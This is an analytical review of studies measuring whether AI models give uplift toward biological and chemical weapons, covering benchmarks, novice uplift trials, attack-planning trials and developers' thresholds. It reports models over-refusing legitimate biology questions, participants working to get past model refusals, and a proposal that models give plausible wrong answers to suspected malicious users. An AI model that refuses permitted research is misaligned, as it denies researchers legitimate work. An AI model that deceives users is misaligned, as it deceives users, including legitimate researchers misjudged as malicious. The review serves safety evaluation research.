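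Other guidance covers what studies should report about their human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, asks in *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025) for participants' expertise in biology and their experience with the model. Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) argue in a position paper that comparisons between models and humans need more rigour and transparency. A claim that a model is "better than an expert" means little if the report doesn't say who the experts were, how long they had or whether anyone paid them to try.

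RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (May 2025) gives advice on both benchmarks and trials for general-purpose AI (GPAI). The later interviews by Paskov and colleagues describe more fully what goes wrong in practice. Their interviewees' proposals include shared libraries of tasks, agreed control conditions, and guarantees from developers that a model will stay the same for the length of a study. These would make trials easier to compare, though a flaw in a shared task could affect every study that used it. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) sets out similar principles, drawing on medicine, economics and psychology.

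### Measuring a model with its safeguards in place

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, records which part of a system intervened, whether by warning the user, removing text or refusing. Mahato does this because a biology assistant may combine one company's model with a filter that someone else adds. If the model refuses a request, the filter never has to act, but someone who simply counted blocked requests would still credit the filter.

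The central measure is selectivity, which is how much more often the system intervenes on risky requests than on similar harmless ones:

selectivity = share of risky requests affected − share of harmless requests affected.

A system that refuses everything has a selectivity of zero, because both shares are 100%. Mahato splits the total into the model's own contribution and the change made by the added filter.

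In the main test, Mahato combined two models with three filters each. Two of the six combinations met criteria that Mahato had fixed in advance, and both used Claude Opus. The model's own refusals gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. One filter reduced this by 4.3 points and the other left it unchanged, so neither filter explains the result. Counting only blocked requests would have made both filters look effective.

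Mahato then tested the same two combinations on 104 new pairs of harmless and adversarial questions. They still intervened more often on the adversarial ones, but Mahato could not confirm that they affected at most 20% of the harmless ones, because the upper estimates were 51.8% and 40.9%. An added filter can't fix this if the model itself refuses too many harmless questions. In an earlier stage of the study, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 33.1% of one set of legitimate biology questions, already above the 20% limit, whereas Gemini 3.5 and o4-mini refused none.

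Mahato uses "uplift" to mean a change in benchmark results compared with a reference version of the system. No people used the assistant, and Mahato doesn't claim to have measured any reduction in biological risk. Mahato also couldn't establish what dangerous information remained in edited answers, because none of the automated graders passed the study's reliability checks. To measure uplift in people's abilities despite safeguards, researchers could give one group the protected model, another the same model without its safeguards, and a third only the internet. The gap between the first and third groups would show how much the protected model still helped.

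### Did the early studies test the right thing?

Good reporting doesn't help much if a study tests the wrong thing. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, argue that research on AI and biological weapons lacked both a sound account of how a model would lead to harm and a reliable way to test such an account. Several of them worked for Cohere or Mistral AI, which develop language models and have a stake in the conclusion, but readers can check their criticisms against the studies.

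Of four early studies of language models, the first used three groups of three or four students without scientific training and had no internet-only comparison, so it could not measure uplift. RAND's study had 45 participants and OpenAI's had 100, and neither found a statistically significant difference between people with a model and people with only the internet. Anthropic reported "minor uplift" from Claude 3 but did not fully report its methods or say whether the result was statistically significant. One contractor, Gryphon Scientific, was involved in three of the four studies, so they were not fully independent of one another.

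Peppin and colleagues' larger objection was that all four stopped at information and planning. They knew of no experiment connecting better information to success at the later stages of an attack. They recommended studying the whole chain from intention to release, and paying more attention to models trained or fine-tuned for biology than to general chatbots. They concluded that biological harm from AI was more a future risk than an immediate one, but warned against dismissing it.

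The evidence supports their criticism of the methods better than their claim that existing models did not meaningfully increase the risk. Two small studies without significant results can't establish that claim. Neither ruled out a moderate uplift, and both tested models that are now several generations old. The size of the danger remained unknown, which was a reason to run better trials.

Later trials have partly fixed this. The 2025 trial that METR describes randomly assigned 153 novices to a group with models or an internet-only group, and had them do physical lab work for eight weeks. It had the comparison that the first study lacked, and it tested more than planning. The study by Gupta and colleagues extended controlled comparisons to chemical, radiological and nuclear plans.

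Much of the chain from a model's help to actual harm is still untested. METR acknowledges that the laboratory trial directly addressed only one threat, a novice using AI to do laboratory work they could not otherwise do. Trials of whether models help expert teams develop new weapons would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no agreed measure of success for new research. METR also says it is unclear whether trials overestimate or underestimate the effect outside a study. Some of what Peppin and colleagues ask for may never be possible, because nobody can ethically test whether participants would obtain a dangerous agent and release it.

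### How developers decide that a model is dangerous

Developers have to decide whether to release each model before this evidence is complete. Many have set capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which they have promised stronger safeguards. OpenAI watches for "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Anthropic for models that "significantly help" someone deploy CBRN weapons. Neither wording includes a number, so someone must judge whether each result meets the threshold.

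It is often easier to show that a model lacks an ability than that it has one. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical developer whose multiple-choice exam is much easier than real laboratory work. Novices score 60% on the exam. A model that scores lower almost certainly can't give expert laboratory advice. A higher score is only weak evidence that a model can, because it could do well on the exam and still lack the skill that the harder work requires.

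While models scored worse than experts on biology exams, the results could be used to rule out dangerous uplift. Once models scored better than experts, the results could no longer rule it out, but they didn't show that a novice could use a model to build a weapon either. Several developers responded by strengthening safeguards whenever they could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold. This rule puts the burden of proof on developers to show that a model is safe. It can also hinder legitimate research by restricting a model that gives malicious actors little real help.

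OpenAI applied this reasoning in July 2025 to ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as "High" in biology and chemistry as a precaution, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, which is the threshold for that rating.

Anthropic separates chemical and biological risk into two kinds, CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 concerns known weapons and individuals or small groups with limited resources. CB-2 concerns new weapons that could do far more damage than COVID-19, made by better-resourced groups that might include experts. The division resembles OpenAI's distinction between access and novelty.

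In its February 2026 report, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 had high levels of biological and chemical knowledge, and it kept the model under its stronger set of protections, called ASL-3. These include filters that check conversations in real time, manual vetting of users who are exempt from the filters, and security against theft of the model's weights. With these protections in place, Anthropic rated the risk from known weapons "very low but not negligible". The rating covers only the protected service, so it would not apply if the model's weights became public.

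Anthropic judged that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift on new weapons to groups that already had substantial resources, or give novices enough help to develop such weapons. It rated this risk low "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic has since released more capable models, so these judgments may not apply to its current ones.

The report also distinguishes the risk Anthropic adds beyond other developers' systems from the risk the world would face if every developer had similar models and practices. The second figure is useful because the baseline for the first rises with each release. A company could truthfully say it adds little risk because its rivals are equally dangerous, but the second figure would still include their combined risk.

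Trials are too slow for these decisions. Developers usually have days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, while the 2025 laboratory trial lasted eight weeks, during which four new frontier models appeared. METR proposes running large trials perhaps twice a year to check whether the quicker tests are reliable. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores, and running another trial if the predicted uplift is too high. However, there are few past trials to base such predictions on, and the relationship between scores and uplift could change as users become more skilled.

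METR's proposal assumes that a developer can correct a mistake. If a trial finds that a closed model gives more help than expected, its developer can tighten the safeguards. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copied it, so the case for testing before release is much stronger for these models. A trial that finishes after release can still inform decisions about the next one.

### Developers grade themselves

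One objection to this system is that the companies write their own thresholds, choose the tests, interpret the results and profit from releasing the model. In its report, Anthropic concludes that its continued development of AI passes "a societal cost-benefit test" partly because it keeps the company in a position to do beneficial things. The conclusion may be right, but Anthropic has an obvious interest in reaching it. McCaslin and colleagues point to cases in which companies used flawed or selective evidence to reassure the public, such as Volkswagen's emissions tests and the tobacco industry's research. They don't accuse AI developers of the same conduct, but argue that a safety claim is hard to trust if outsiders can't examine it.

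Developers reply that they do open their work to scrutiny. OpenAI has promised to publish the scope of its testing and its reasons for releasing a model. Anthropic has promised to publish key information about its evaluations, except for sensitive details. Several developers also share more with government safety institutes than they publish. They have a good reason to keep some information from the public, since a full account of a dangerous answer could help an attacker.

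This reply answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge of self-interest. An outside institute that sees the full results can confirm that a developer described them honestly. But it usually sees them under the developer's deadline, and the developer can still set the threshold too high or release the model despite the institute's doubts. STREAM recommends that companies report what result would have changed their conclusion, whether they registered this before testing, how long they had to interpret the results before release, and whether there were notable disagreements about what they meant. It doesn't require registration, but registering would make it harder for a company to move its threshold after seeing the score.

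## Do models, and novices who use them, match experts on written tests?

The best models now outscore human specialists on most written biology tests. A study from early 2026 found that novices who use models also do much better on such tests than novices with only the internet. How far either result applies to a malicious actor depends on the format of the questions, the specialists' test conditions, and how much of the work the question writer had already done.

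### What the question sets cover

LAB-Bench was among the first suites to test everyday research work instead of textbook knowledge. Its multiple-choice questions cover finding facts in papers, reading figures and tables, searching databases, interpreting DNA sequences and planning experiments. In one part, ProtocolQA, the writers put a mistake into a laboratory procedure and describe the failed result, and the test-taker has to work out what went wrong. The newer version by Laurent and colleagues uses longer, more complex procedures.

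The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, some with images. The biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety made the test, and they chose methods with dual-use potential but left out overtly hazardous material. Each question comes with several statements, and the test-taker must mark every correct one and no others. If any combination of five statements could be correct, a random guess is right only about 3% of the time, compared with 25% on an ordinary exam question with four options and one answer.

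SecureBio uses the same format for two related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) covers methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs, and the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with pathogens that a panel of experts considered especially open to misuse. A fourth test, World Class Biology, has 96 questions on very rare knowledge. It requires written answers, which graders check against lists of points that must or must not appear.

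### How the experts took the tests

A claim that a model beats experts depends on how well the experts' score reflects their ability. For the VCT, each virologist answered questions within their own specialties. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* gives their average as 22.1%. They had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could consult anything except language models and colleagues. The biologists whom Skarlinski and colleagues tested on literature questions had about a week and got about two-thirds right. The tests differ too much for the gap to show the effect of time alone, but the virologists might well have scored higher than 22.1% with more time.

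*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) describes its expert baseline more fully than most. The benchmark has three computer tasks that require both biology and programming. The experts had a relevant doctorate or equivalent industry experience, at least a year of laboratory work in molecular biology and two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task and received $200 for each one they finished. The researchers used screenshots to check that they weren't using AI. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, for a total of 175 hours, and their average scores ranged from 20% to 33%.

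All eight models in that study beat the median expert on all three tasks, once the researchers set aside refusals. But the experts lost marks for faulty programs as well as faulty biology. A biologist working with a programmer might have done much better, and Anterola and colleagues' expert teams would presumably include both. The models did best where the methods were well documented and worst on a task with no published method. That fits the earlier picture of models as better at using the literature than at going beyond it.

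### From below the experts to above them

In early 2023, models mostly scored below experts on public biology tests. They then improved so quickly that most of these tests stopped being useful for comparing them, according to Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. For example, experts scored 60% on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, a test of conceptual knowledge. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* reports that OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, scored around 87%.

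Models took longer to beat experts on the VCT. SecureBio found that Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist. By spring 2025, o3 scored 43.8% and outperformed 94% of the virologists on the same questions. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5 with the filter for biological content switched off. It scored 52.0% and beat every virologist who had taken the test, which only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done before. Newer models have come out since.

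GPT-5.5 also scored 56.2% on the MBCT, 64.7% on the HPCT and 53.2% on World Class Biology. According to SecureBio, it outscored every expert on the first two tests and all but one on World Class Biology. That expert had answered only two questions in their field, so the comparison with them means little. The model still got nearly half the questions wrong on the VCT, where it scored 52.0%.

ProtocolQA is a partial exception to this trend. OpenAI made a version that requires written answers, and reported in 2026 that GPT-5.3 Codex scored 43.8% on it, below an expert baseline of 54%. Models also do less well on some broader tests of professional work. In OpenAI's *LifeSciBench*, which covers seven kinds of scientific work and grades answers against lists written by experts, the best of five models passed 36.1% of the tasks.

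RAND compared leading models on biology tests in 2025, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) cites that comparison among the studies in which models matched or exceeded experts. A later RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), used item response theory, a statistical method that estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. The study found that many questions no longer provide useful information but a group of harder ones still does. It also found that recent progress has been concentrated in difficult tasks that researchers think are relevant to real risks. An average across all the questions would partly hide this progress, because models can't improve on questions they already answer correctly.

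### Novices with models and novices with a search engine

All of these scores come from models working alone. Zhang and colleagues, mainly from SecureBio and the AI data company Scale AI, studied what people could do with language models. They recruited 57 novices, by which they meant people with little or no experience of complex biological experiments. Some had experience testing language models, so they may have been better at using them than most people.

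The study used eight task sets, at least five of them written by SecureBio. Ten participants, most with backgrounds in subjects such as English or psychology, answered questions from the VCT, MBCT, HPCT, LAB-Bench, World Class Biology and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard academic questions. They alternated between using models and using only the internet with each question. The other 47 had science or engineering backgrounds and could program. Most of them did a single long task, from either ABC-Bench or a virology design exercise, and the researchers assigned each person to one of these two conditions, models or only the internet.

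Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for most of the exam questions to 13 hours for the virology exercise. People in the model group could use several models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a deep research agent, and compare the models' answers. Claude Opus 4 became available halfway through, but only 11% of participants used it. The control group had to use a search setting that hid Google's AI-written answers. Every half hour, participants recorded their best answer so far and how confident they were.

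The group with models did better on seven of the eight task sets. It averaged 27.7% on the VCT, compared with 5.1% for the control group, and 41.3% on the HPCT, compared with 10.4%. On most of the sets, people with models kept improving as they worked, while the control group's scores barely changed after the first answers, so a short trial would have missed some of the uplift.

### What "4.16 times more accurate" means

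Zhang and colleagues found that, across their combined results, novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate than novices without them (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). The blog post *Novice Uplift?*, which its author drafted with help from a chatbot, argues that this figure is less impressive given the underlying scores, which were about 5% without models and 17% with them.

The critic has the scores right. The paper gives adjusted accuracies of "approximately 5%" and "over 17%". The phrase "4.16 times more accurate" is also slightly misleading, because the paper labels the interval as one for an odds ratio, which compares odds instead of percentages:

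odds = chance of a right answer ÷ chance of a wrong answer.

An accuracy of 5% corresponds to odds of 5 to 95, or about 0.053. Multiplying these odds by the odds ratio of 4.16 gives 0.219, which corresponds to an accuracy of about 18%. So the novices with models were right about three and a half times as often as the control group, not 4.16 times. If the control group's accuracy was exactly 5%, the confidence interval corresponds to accuracies from about 12% to 27% for the group with models.

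The models added about 12 or 13 right answers per hundred questions, and people who used them still got more than 80 wrong. The ratio of the two groups' scores doesn't show this, and it is large partly because the control group scored only 5.1%. Random guessing on this test earns a few percent, so the novices with a search engine may have learned almost nothing useful.

But these percentages don't show that the novices' "absolute competence remains low", as the critic concludes. Even the virologists scored only about 22% on the VCT in their own specialties. Someone who judges four of five statements correctly gets no marks, so a person with a low score can still know a good deal. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes each answer needed to become correct, and by this measure the group with models was closer at every checkpoint. The scores are useful for comparing groups, but they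 don't estimate how often someone would succeed at a real task.

The headline figure also averages very different results. The largest gap was on one ABC-Bench task, where people with models averaged 77.8% and the control group averaged 16.7%. On another ABC-Bench task, everyone in both groups scored zero.

### Better than experts, worse than the model

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices with models beat experts on three of the four task sets that had expert scores. The table compares the two groups on three of SecureBio's tests and includes SecureBio's later scores for GPT-5.5. The novices answered only a sample of the questions, so small differences between the columns mean little.

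| Test | Novices with 2025 models | Experts without models | GPT-5.5 alone, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 27.7% | 22.2% | 52.0% |
| HPCT | 41.3% | 31.0% | 64.7% |
| MBCT | 25.3% | 32.5% | 56.2% |

The comparison with experts was unequal because novices had up to 90 minutes per question, experts had 15 to 30, and no group of experts used models. The result is evidence that a novice with a model and plenty of time can match a specialist with less time and no model, at least on questions like these. Scale AI's *LLM Novice Uplift* claims more than this when it says that an LLM can sometimes approximate years of study in hours. Years of study also teach specialists which questions to ask, a skill the test did not measure because it supplied the questions.

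Novices often did worse than the models they were using. Models alone scored 49.2% on the MBCT and 60.5% on LAB-Bench, while novices with models scored 25.3% and 42.2%. The novices would have done better by copying a good model's answer. Many tried to check what the models told them, and about half expressed doubt about which model to believe. Those who deferred more to the models tended to score higher.

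If people using a model score worse than the model alone, the measured uplift understates what the model could give someone who trusted it more. On an exam, the model's solo score is then the better guide to what a novice could achieve. But trusting a model helps only when it's usually right, and participants in the study judged that poorly. When they said they were 100% confident, those with models were right about 45% of the time and those without about 35%. In Esvelt's small trial, trained biologists accepted a model's false premise and built on it, so checking less could also make results worse.

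On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, people with models scored 27.8%, above the best model's 21.1%. But the sample had only 18 questions, so 27.8% is equivalent to five right answers. A few participants also found questions from this exam posted online, so the researchers stopped collecting data for it early.

### When both groups had the paper

The long virology exercise was the only task set on which models did not help. The control group scored 58.2% and the group with models scored 53.4%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Only in this exercise did Zhang and colleagues give every participant the main scientific paper behind the tasks and two hours to study it. They suspect that participants therefore had to interpret literature rather than find it.

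If they are right, the finding would suggest that much of a model's value to a novice in literature synthesis lies in identifying and supplying the right source, and that a programmer with the paper and a day to spend can manage without a model. It would also mean that whoever chose the paper gave both groups much of the help they received.

Other explanations are possible. Only about 15 people attempted the exercise, which may be too few to reveal a moderate difference. The researchers also accidentally left part of the instructions out of its final stage. When they tested four models on their own, two refused most or all of the requests, so some participants may have had less help than on other tasks. A single paper is also an easy case, and a novice might need much more help interpreting ten papers that disagreed. A study could test this by giving some participants the relevant papers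 and others only a search engine, and giving some of each group a model.

### Did the safeguards get in the way?

Zhang and colleagues report that 89.6% of participants with access to models did not indicate any difficulty overcoming safeguards. They conclude that current safeguards "hardly even mitigate" dangerous use in biology.

The 89.6% figure is weaker than it sounds. After each task, participants wrote freely about how it went, and software based on a language model labelled 10.4% as reporting a struggle with safeguards. The 89.6% is everyone else. The suggested prompts for these comments didn't mention safeguards, so someone who met a refusal and moved on might never have written about it. The labels also look unreliable. The software recorded a refusal by a model for 24.7% of the group with models, but also for 22.1% of the control group, who weren't supposed to be using models.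 The 89.6% also fits a count of 69 out of 77, but the study had only 57 participants, so the analysis apparently counted some people more than once.

*Novice Uplift?* raises a different objection, that only the virology exercise was sensitive enough to trigger safeguards, so the lack of friction elsewhere was unsurprising. This is partly right, since the VCT deliberately avoids overtly hazardous material, but other tests also triggered safeguards in some models. SecureBio found that Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the HPCT and over half of the MBCT, and that GPT-5.4 refused 35% of the HPCT. Other models answered nearly all of the same questions. Whether a novice met resistance probably depended largely on which model they used, and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most popular in the study, handled a third of all messages.

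Zhang and colleagues also suggest that a plausible but wrong answer might deter a malicious user better than a refusal, because a user who is refused knows to look elsewhere. They didn't run an experiment to compare the two, but the critic considers this idea more valuable than the paper's headline. Wrong answers would also do more damage than refusals when the system wrongly suspected a legitimate researcher, who wouldn't know the information was false.

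### How much the tests can be trusted

Multiple-choice questions probably inflate some of the models' scores, because a model can recognise a right answer that it could not have produced, but the format can't explain their whole advantage over experts. The problem certainly affects LAB-Bench, where accuracy fell sharply in the newer version with open questions. It affects SecureBio's tests less, because they make guessing difficult, and hardly affects World Class Biology, where models also beat nearly all the experts when the answers were written.

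Contamination is a separate problem. If a test's questions and answers are online, a model may have learned them in training, and its score then reflects memory. LAB-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam are the most exposed because they are public. SecureBio keeps the answers to its main tests private. A model could still have been trained on the papers behind a question, but that isn't a flaw in a test of how well models use published science, because a malicious actor's model could have been trained on them too.

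The small sample is a more serious limitation of the novice study. The exam results all come from ten people, and typically only two of them worked on each question. Having many questions makes the average for those ten more precise, but doesn't show how much other novices would differ from them. The ten also switched conditions in a fixed alternating order, although *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary from the University of Virginia, describes the study as a randomised trial. The control group could also have secretly used chatbots. Zhang and colleagues consider this unlikely because most of the ten worked in person for an hourly wage, with no reward for a high score. However, this arrangement also gave them little reason to persist when they were stuck, and a committed attacker might get more out of either a search engine or a model.

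These tests, like expert red teaming, use questions that already contain some of the expertise. A participant can paste an expert's description of a problem into a model, and about 80% of those with models asked for a direct answer at some point. A novice working alone might not realise that an experiment had failed, or might leave out the one detail that explains why. The tests could therefore overstate how much a model would help.

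Zhang and colleagues argue that tests with people partly answer such criticisms. Asking a model a single question can't show whether a novice would understand the reply, ask a useful follow-up or notice a mistake, and their study let participants do all of these for hours. It shows that access to a model changes what people can answer, which testing the model alone could not. But participants were still given an expert's question and only had to answer it on a screen. In the 2025 laboratory trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 5.2% of novices with models completed the whole workflow, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet.

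## Do people write more workable attack plans with a model's help?

Planning an attack comes between answering exam questions and doing laboratory work. A planner has to choose an approach, put the steps in order and notice what is missing, without a set of questions to follow. Since 2023, several groups have asked volunteers to plan mock attacks with and without a model. Their results differ a good deal, partly because the models improved and partly because the groups recruited different people and scored the plans differently.

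### A classroom exercise and a seven-week red team

In the first exercise, three groups of non-scientists in a class at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent an hour testing whether chatbots could help an untrained person cause a pandemic (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023, *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*). The chatbots named pathogens that specialists already considered serious threats and pointed to published methods, but missed an essential requirement for one of the pathogens.

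Soice and colleagues inferred that language models would make pandemic agents "widely accessible" once scientists had credibly identified them, even to people with little or no laboratory training. The exercise can't support this, since it had no internet-only group and the students could use search engines alongside the chatbots. The students had also heard experts discuss biological risks earlier in the course, which would have given them some idea of what to ask. Soice and colleagues call it a qualitative exercise, not a rigorous experiment, and acknowledge that chatbots could not yet show a non-expert how to reliably cause a pandemic. The exercise justified running a controlled study, and some of the same researchers followed it with a hackathon on an open-weight model later that year.

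Unlike the class, RAND's study compared teams that had a model with teams that didn't. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, gave teams of three people seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per person, to plan a biological attack. Twelve standard teams worked on four scenarios. For each scenario, one team had only the internet, one also had a model that the report calls LLM A, and one had a different model, LLM B. Mouton and colleagues suggested that each team include a strategist, someone with relevant biology experience and someone who knew language models.

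Four biologists and four security specialists rated the plans from 1, for a wholly unworkable plan, to 9, for a flawless one. They then met for two days, heard the lowest and highest scorers explain their reasons, and scored the plans again. Mouton and colleagues combined the two kinds of rating with a geometric mean:

viability = √(biological feasibility × operational feasibility).

This formula penalises a plan that is strong in one respect and weak in the other, which makes sense because a plan whose biology doesn't work will fail even with good logistics. One team scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives an ordinary average of about 2.9 but a viability of 2.37.

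The teams with a model averaged 3.30 and the teams without one averaged 3.52. If the models had made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about 64% of the time (p = 0.64). Twelve teams is a small sample, and the published scores imply a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 points worse with a model to 0.8 points better. The study is therefore evidence against a large benefit from those models, but it doesn't rule out a modest one. No plan in either group reached the "satisfactory" range, which begins at 7.

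Safeguards probably account for part of the result. LLM A refused many detailed questions, and its users went back to searching the web. LLM B answered more readily, but its users had to check its answers, and some thought it had slowed them down. Users also judged their own progress poorly. One team said it had got the information it needed from LLM B, but its plan was the least viable of the twelve.

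Mouton and colleagues added three more teams to see how much background mattered, and gave all three a model. Two teams had operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans ranked last and third from last among all fifteen. The other team knew language models very well but had no background in biology or operations, and its plan scored highest, at 5.24. Only four experts rated that plan, and they skipped the group discussion, which had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average. With a similar reduction, the plan would probably still have ranked near the top.

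After reading the winning team's chat logs and talking to its members, Mouton and colleagues attributed its biology score mainly to diligent reading of academic papers. A member of another team said that LLM A saved time but offered nothing that wasn't in the literature. The winning team had no biology training, yet it learned a great deal from published science in seven weeks with little help from a model. This is only one team, and its members were researchers, who are used to reading papers, but it shows that an internet baseline can be high when people are capable and have time.

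### OpenAI's trial and the argument over significance

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) describes a larger trial with individuals instead of teams. Fifty participants had doctorates in biology and professional laboratory experience, and fifty were students who had taken at least one university biology course. OpenAI randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-4 and the internet, and the other half to use only the internet. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage from the initial idea to release. The tasks concerned unrelated agents so that nobody's answers would add up to a usable plan, which means the trial didn't test whether anyone could fit the stages together.

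Graders who didn't know which participants had used the model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The model raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 points for the experts and 0.41 for the students. It didn't save time, and tasks took roughly 20 to 30 minutes on average. OpenAI said that even participants without the model found detailed published methods more easily than it had expected.

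The experts and students in the trial used different versions of GPT-4, so the trial can't show that experts benefit more from a model because they ask better questions. The experts had a special research version that didn't refuse dangerous questions, while the students had the ordinary version and spent a noticeable amount of time trying to get past its refusals. Neither version could browse the web, and some people who had access to the model never used it. The refusals, the lack of browsing and the non-use could all have made the measured uplift smaller than what a determined user would get.

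OpenAI reported that none of the differences was statistically significant. It had used the Bonferroni correction, which makes the standard stricter as researchers compare more things:

required p-value = 0.05 ÷ number of comparisons.

Researchers who make twenty comparisons without a correction should expect about one "significant" result by luck. Five tasks, five measures and two groups of people make up to 50 comparisons, and correcting for that many would lower the required p-value from 0.05 to 0.001. In a footnote, OpenAI acknowledged that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had tested nothing else.

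This is why people read the same result in opposite ways. OpenAI said GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", and news reports repeated the reassurance. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, thought the result should worry people. He argued that the correction is meant for researchers who test many things without a clear hypothesis, whereas OpenAI had one obvious hypothesis to test, that a model makes people more accurate. He added that with only 25 people in each condition, a lack of significance was weak reassurance.

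Marcus is right on both points, and OpenAI partly agreed, acknowledging that standard statistical methods mostly guard against false alarms rather than missed dangers.

Marcus's other arguments are weaker. He compares the experts with the model doing better on all five tasks to flipping five coins and getting five tails, a 1 in 32 chance. But the same 50 experts did every task, so the results aren't independent like coin flips. If chance had put slightly stronger biologists in the group with the model, that group would tend to do better on all five. Marcus also points out that on one task, four of the 25 experts with the model reached a score of 8, which OpenAI had chosen as a level of concern, compared with one of the 25 without it. This fourfold difference involves only five people. If the model had no effect, at least four of those five would still be in the group with the model about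 one time in six.

Walsh (2024), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had the same worry about sample size in both the RAND and OpenAI studies and, like Peppin and colleagues, objected that neither went beyond information and planning. The fairest reading of OpenAI's trial is that GPT-4 probably helped the experts somewhat, but nobody knew whether an extra 0.88 points made an attack any more likely to succeed.

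### Larger gains in Anthropic's trials

Anthropic's first planning trial tested Claude 3 with 30 experts in three groups, and Gupta and colleagues list it as finding no significant uplift. Its 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had different results. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a comprehensive plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans against a detailed list of key steps.

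Gupta and colleagues give the results as 2.53 times the control group's performance for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for Sonnet 4. These ratios are hard to interpret without the underlying scores, though they look much larger than the earlier gains. If the scale runs from 0 to 100%, the control group must have averaged less than 40%, or a 2.53-fold increase would exceed the maximum. The Opus 4 result could then be an improvement from 10% to 25% or from 35% to 89%, which would be very different findings. With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually capable participants could also shift an average considerably.

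Anthropic separately had experts red-team the same models. The trade publication The Stack reports that the red teamers noted "substantially increased risk" from Opus 4 in parts of the process of acquiring a biological weapon, but that both models made critical errors that would have stopped many actors from succeeding. Anthropic still applied stronger protections when it released Opus 4, a step it called "precautionary and provisional", according to Epoch AI.

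In 2026, Anthropic ran two easily confused trials of Claude Mythos Preview. Participants wrote a virology protocol in one and a plan for a catastrophic biological scenario in the other. *Section 2* of an unofficial online summary of the company's system card reports that participants using Mythos Preview in the virology trial averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Opus 4.6 and 5.6 for Opus 4.5, and that nobody produced a complete protocol. Scores of 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with only the internet, which are sometimes cited for Mythos Preview, also appear to come from this trial. If so, they are evidence that a model helps biologists write a laboratory procedure but don't measure the quality of an attack plan.

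Anthropic recruits biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise for its uplift trials, according to *CB Threat Models*, another page of the unofficial summary. In the planning trial, no participant wrote a plan that expert graders considered both highly uplifted by the model and credible enough to carry out. This standard excludes credible plans written with only a little help, as well as terrible plans that became mediocre. The result suggests that the model didn't turn anyone from harmless to dangerous within the trial, but it could still have improved many of the plans.

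According to the same page, Mythos Preview tended to prefer complicated approaches to practical ones and was poor at separating feasible plans from infeasible ones. A specialist who reads a hundred papers contributes this judgment. Without it, a model can offer its user many published options but little reason to choose the one that works.

Anthropic's confidence has since declined. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for help with new weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models. It also thought that, without safeguards, the model could significantly help well-resourced actors. In an outside review, MCNAIR found that the decision on Mythos 5.1 rested mostly on red teaming in which the model failed to provide strategic judgment, expert-level ideas and well-calibrated technical guidance. Those failures are evidence of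 the model's weaknesses, but they don't measure uplift. Anthropic has already released a successor, and its *Claude Mythos 5.2* warns that people could misuse the biological abilities of models at this level to create dangerous weapons.

### Amazon's study of four domains

Gupta and colleagues' study of July 2026 is far larger than the earlier planning trials and the only one to compare chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear plans under the same rules. They invited more than 7,000 people, and more than 2,000 registered. The paper reports 527 final participants, but its group sizes add up to 531, a difference too small to affect the conclusions. It also lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, which makes 78, but gives a total of 67. The radiological and nuclear panels had eleven technical experts each and were largely the same people, which would explain the difference.

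Gupta and colleagues divided the participants in each domain into three groups. One group planned for six hours with only the internet, then came back for another four hours to revise their plans with the model. A control group planned for six hours with only the internet and didn't return. The last group had the model from the start and planned for six hours. This gave the researchers two kinds of uplift to calculate:

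generative uplift = average score of plans written with the model − average score of plans written without it

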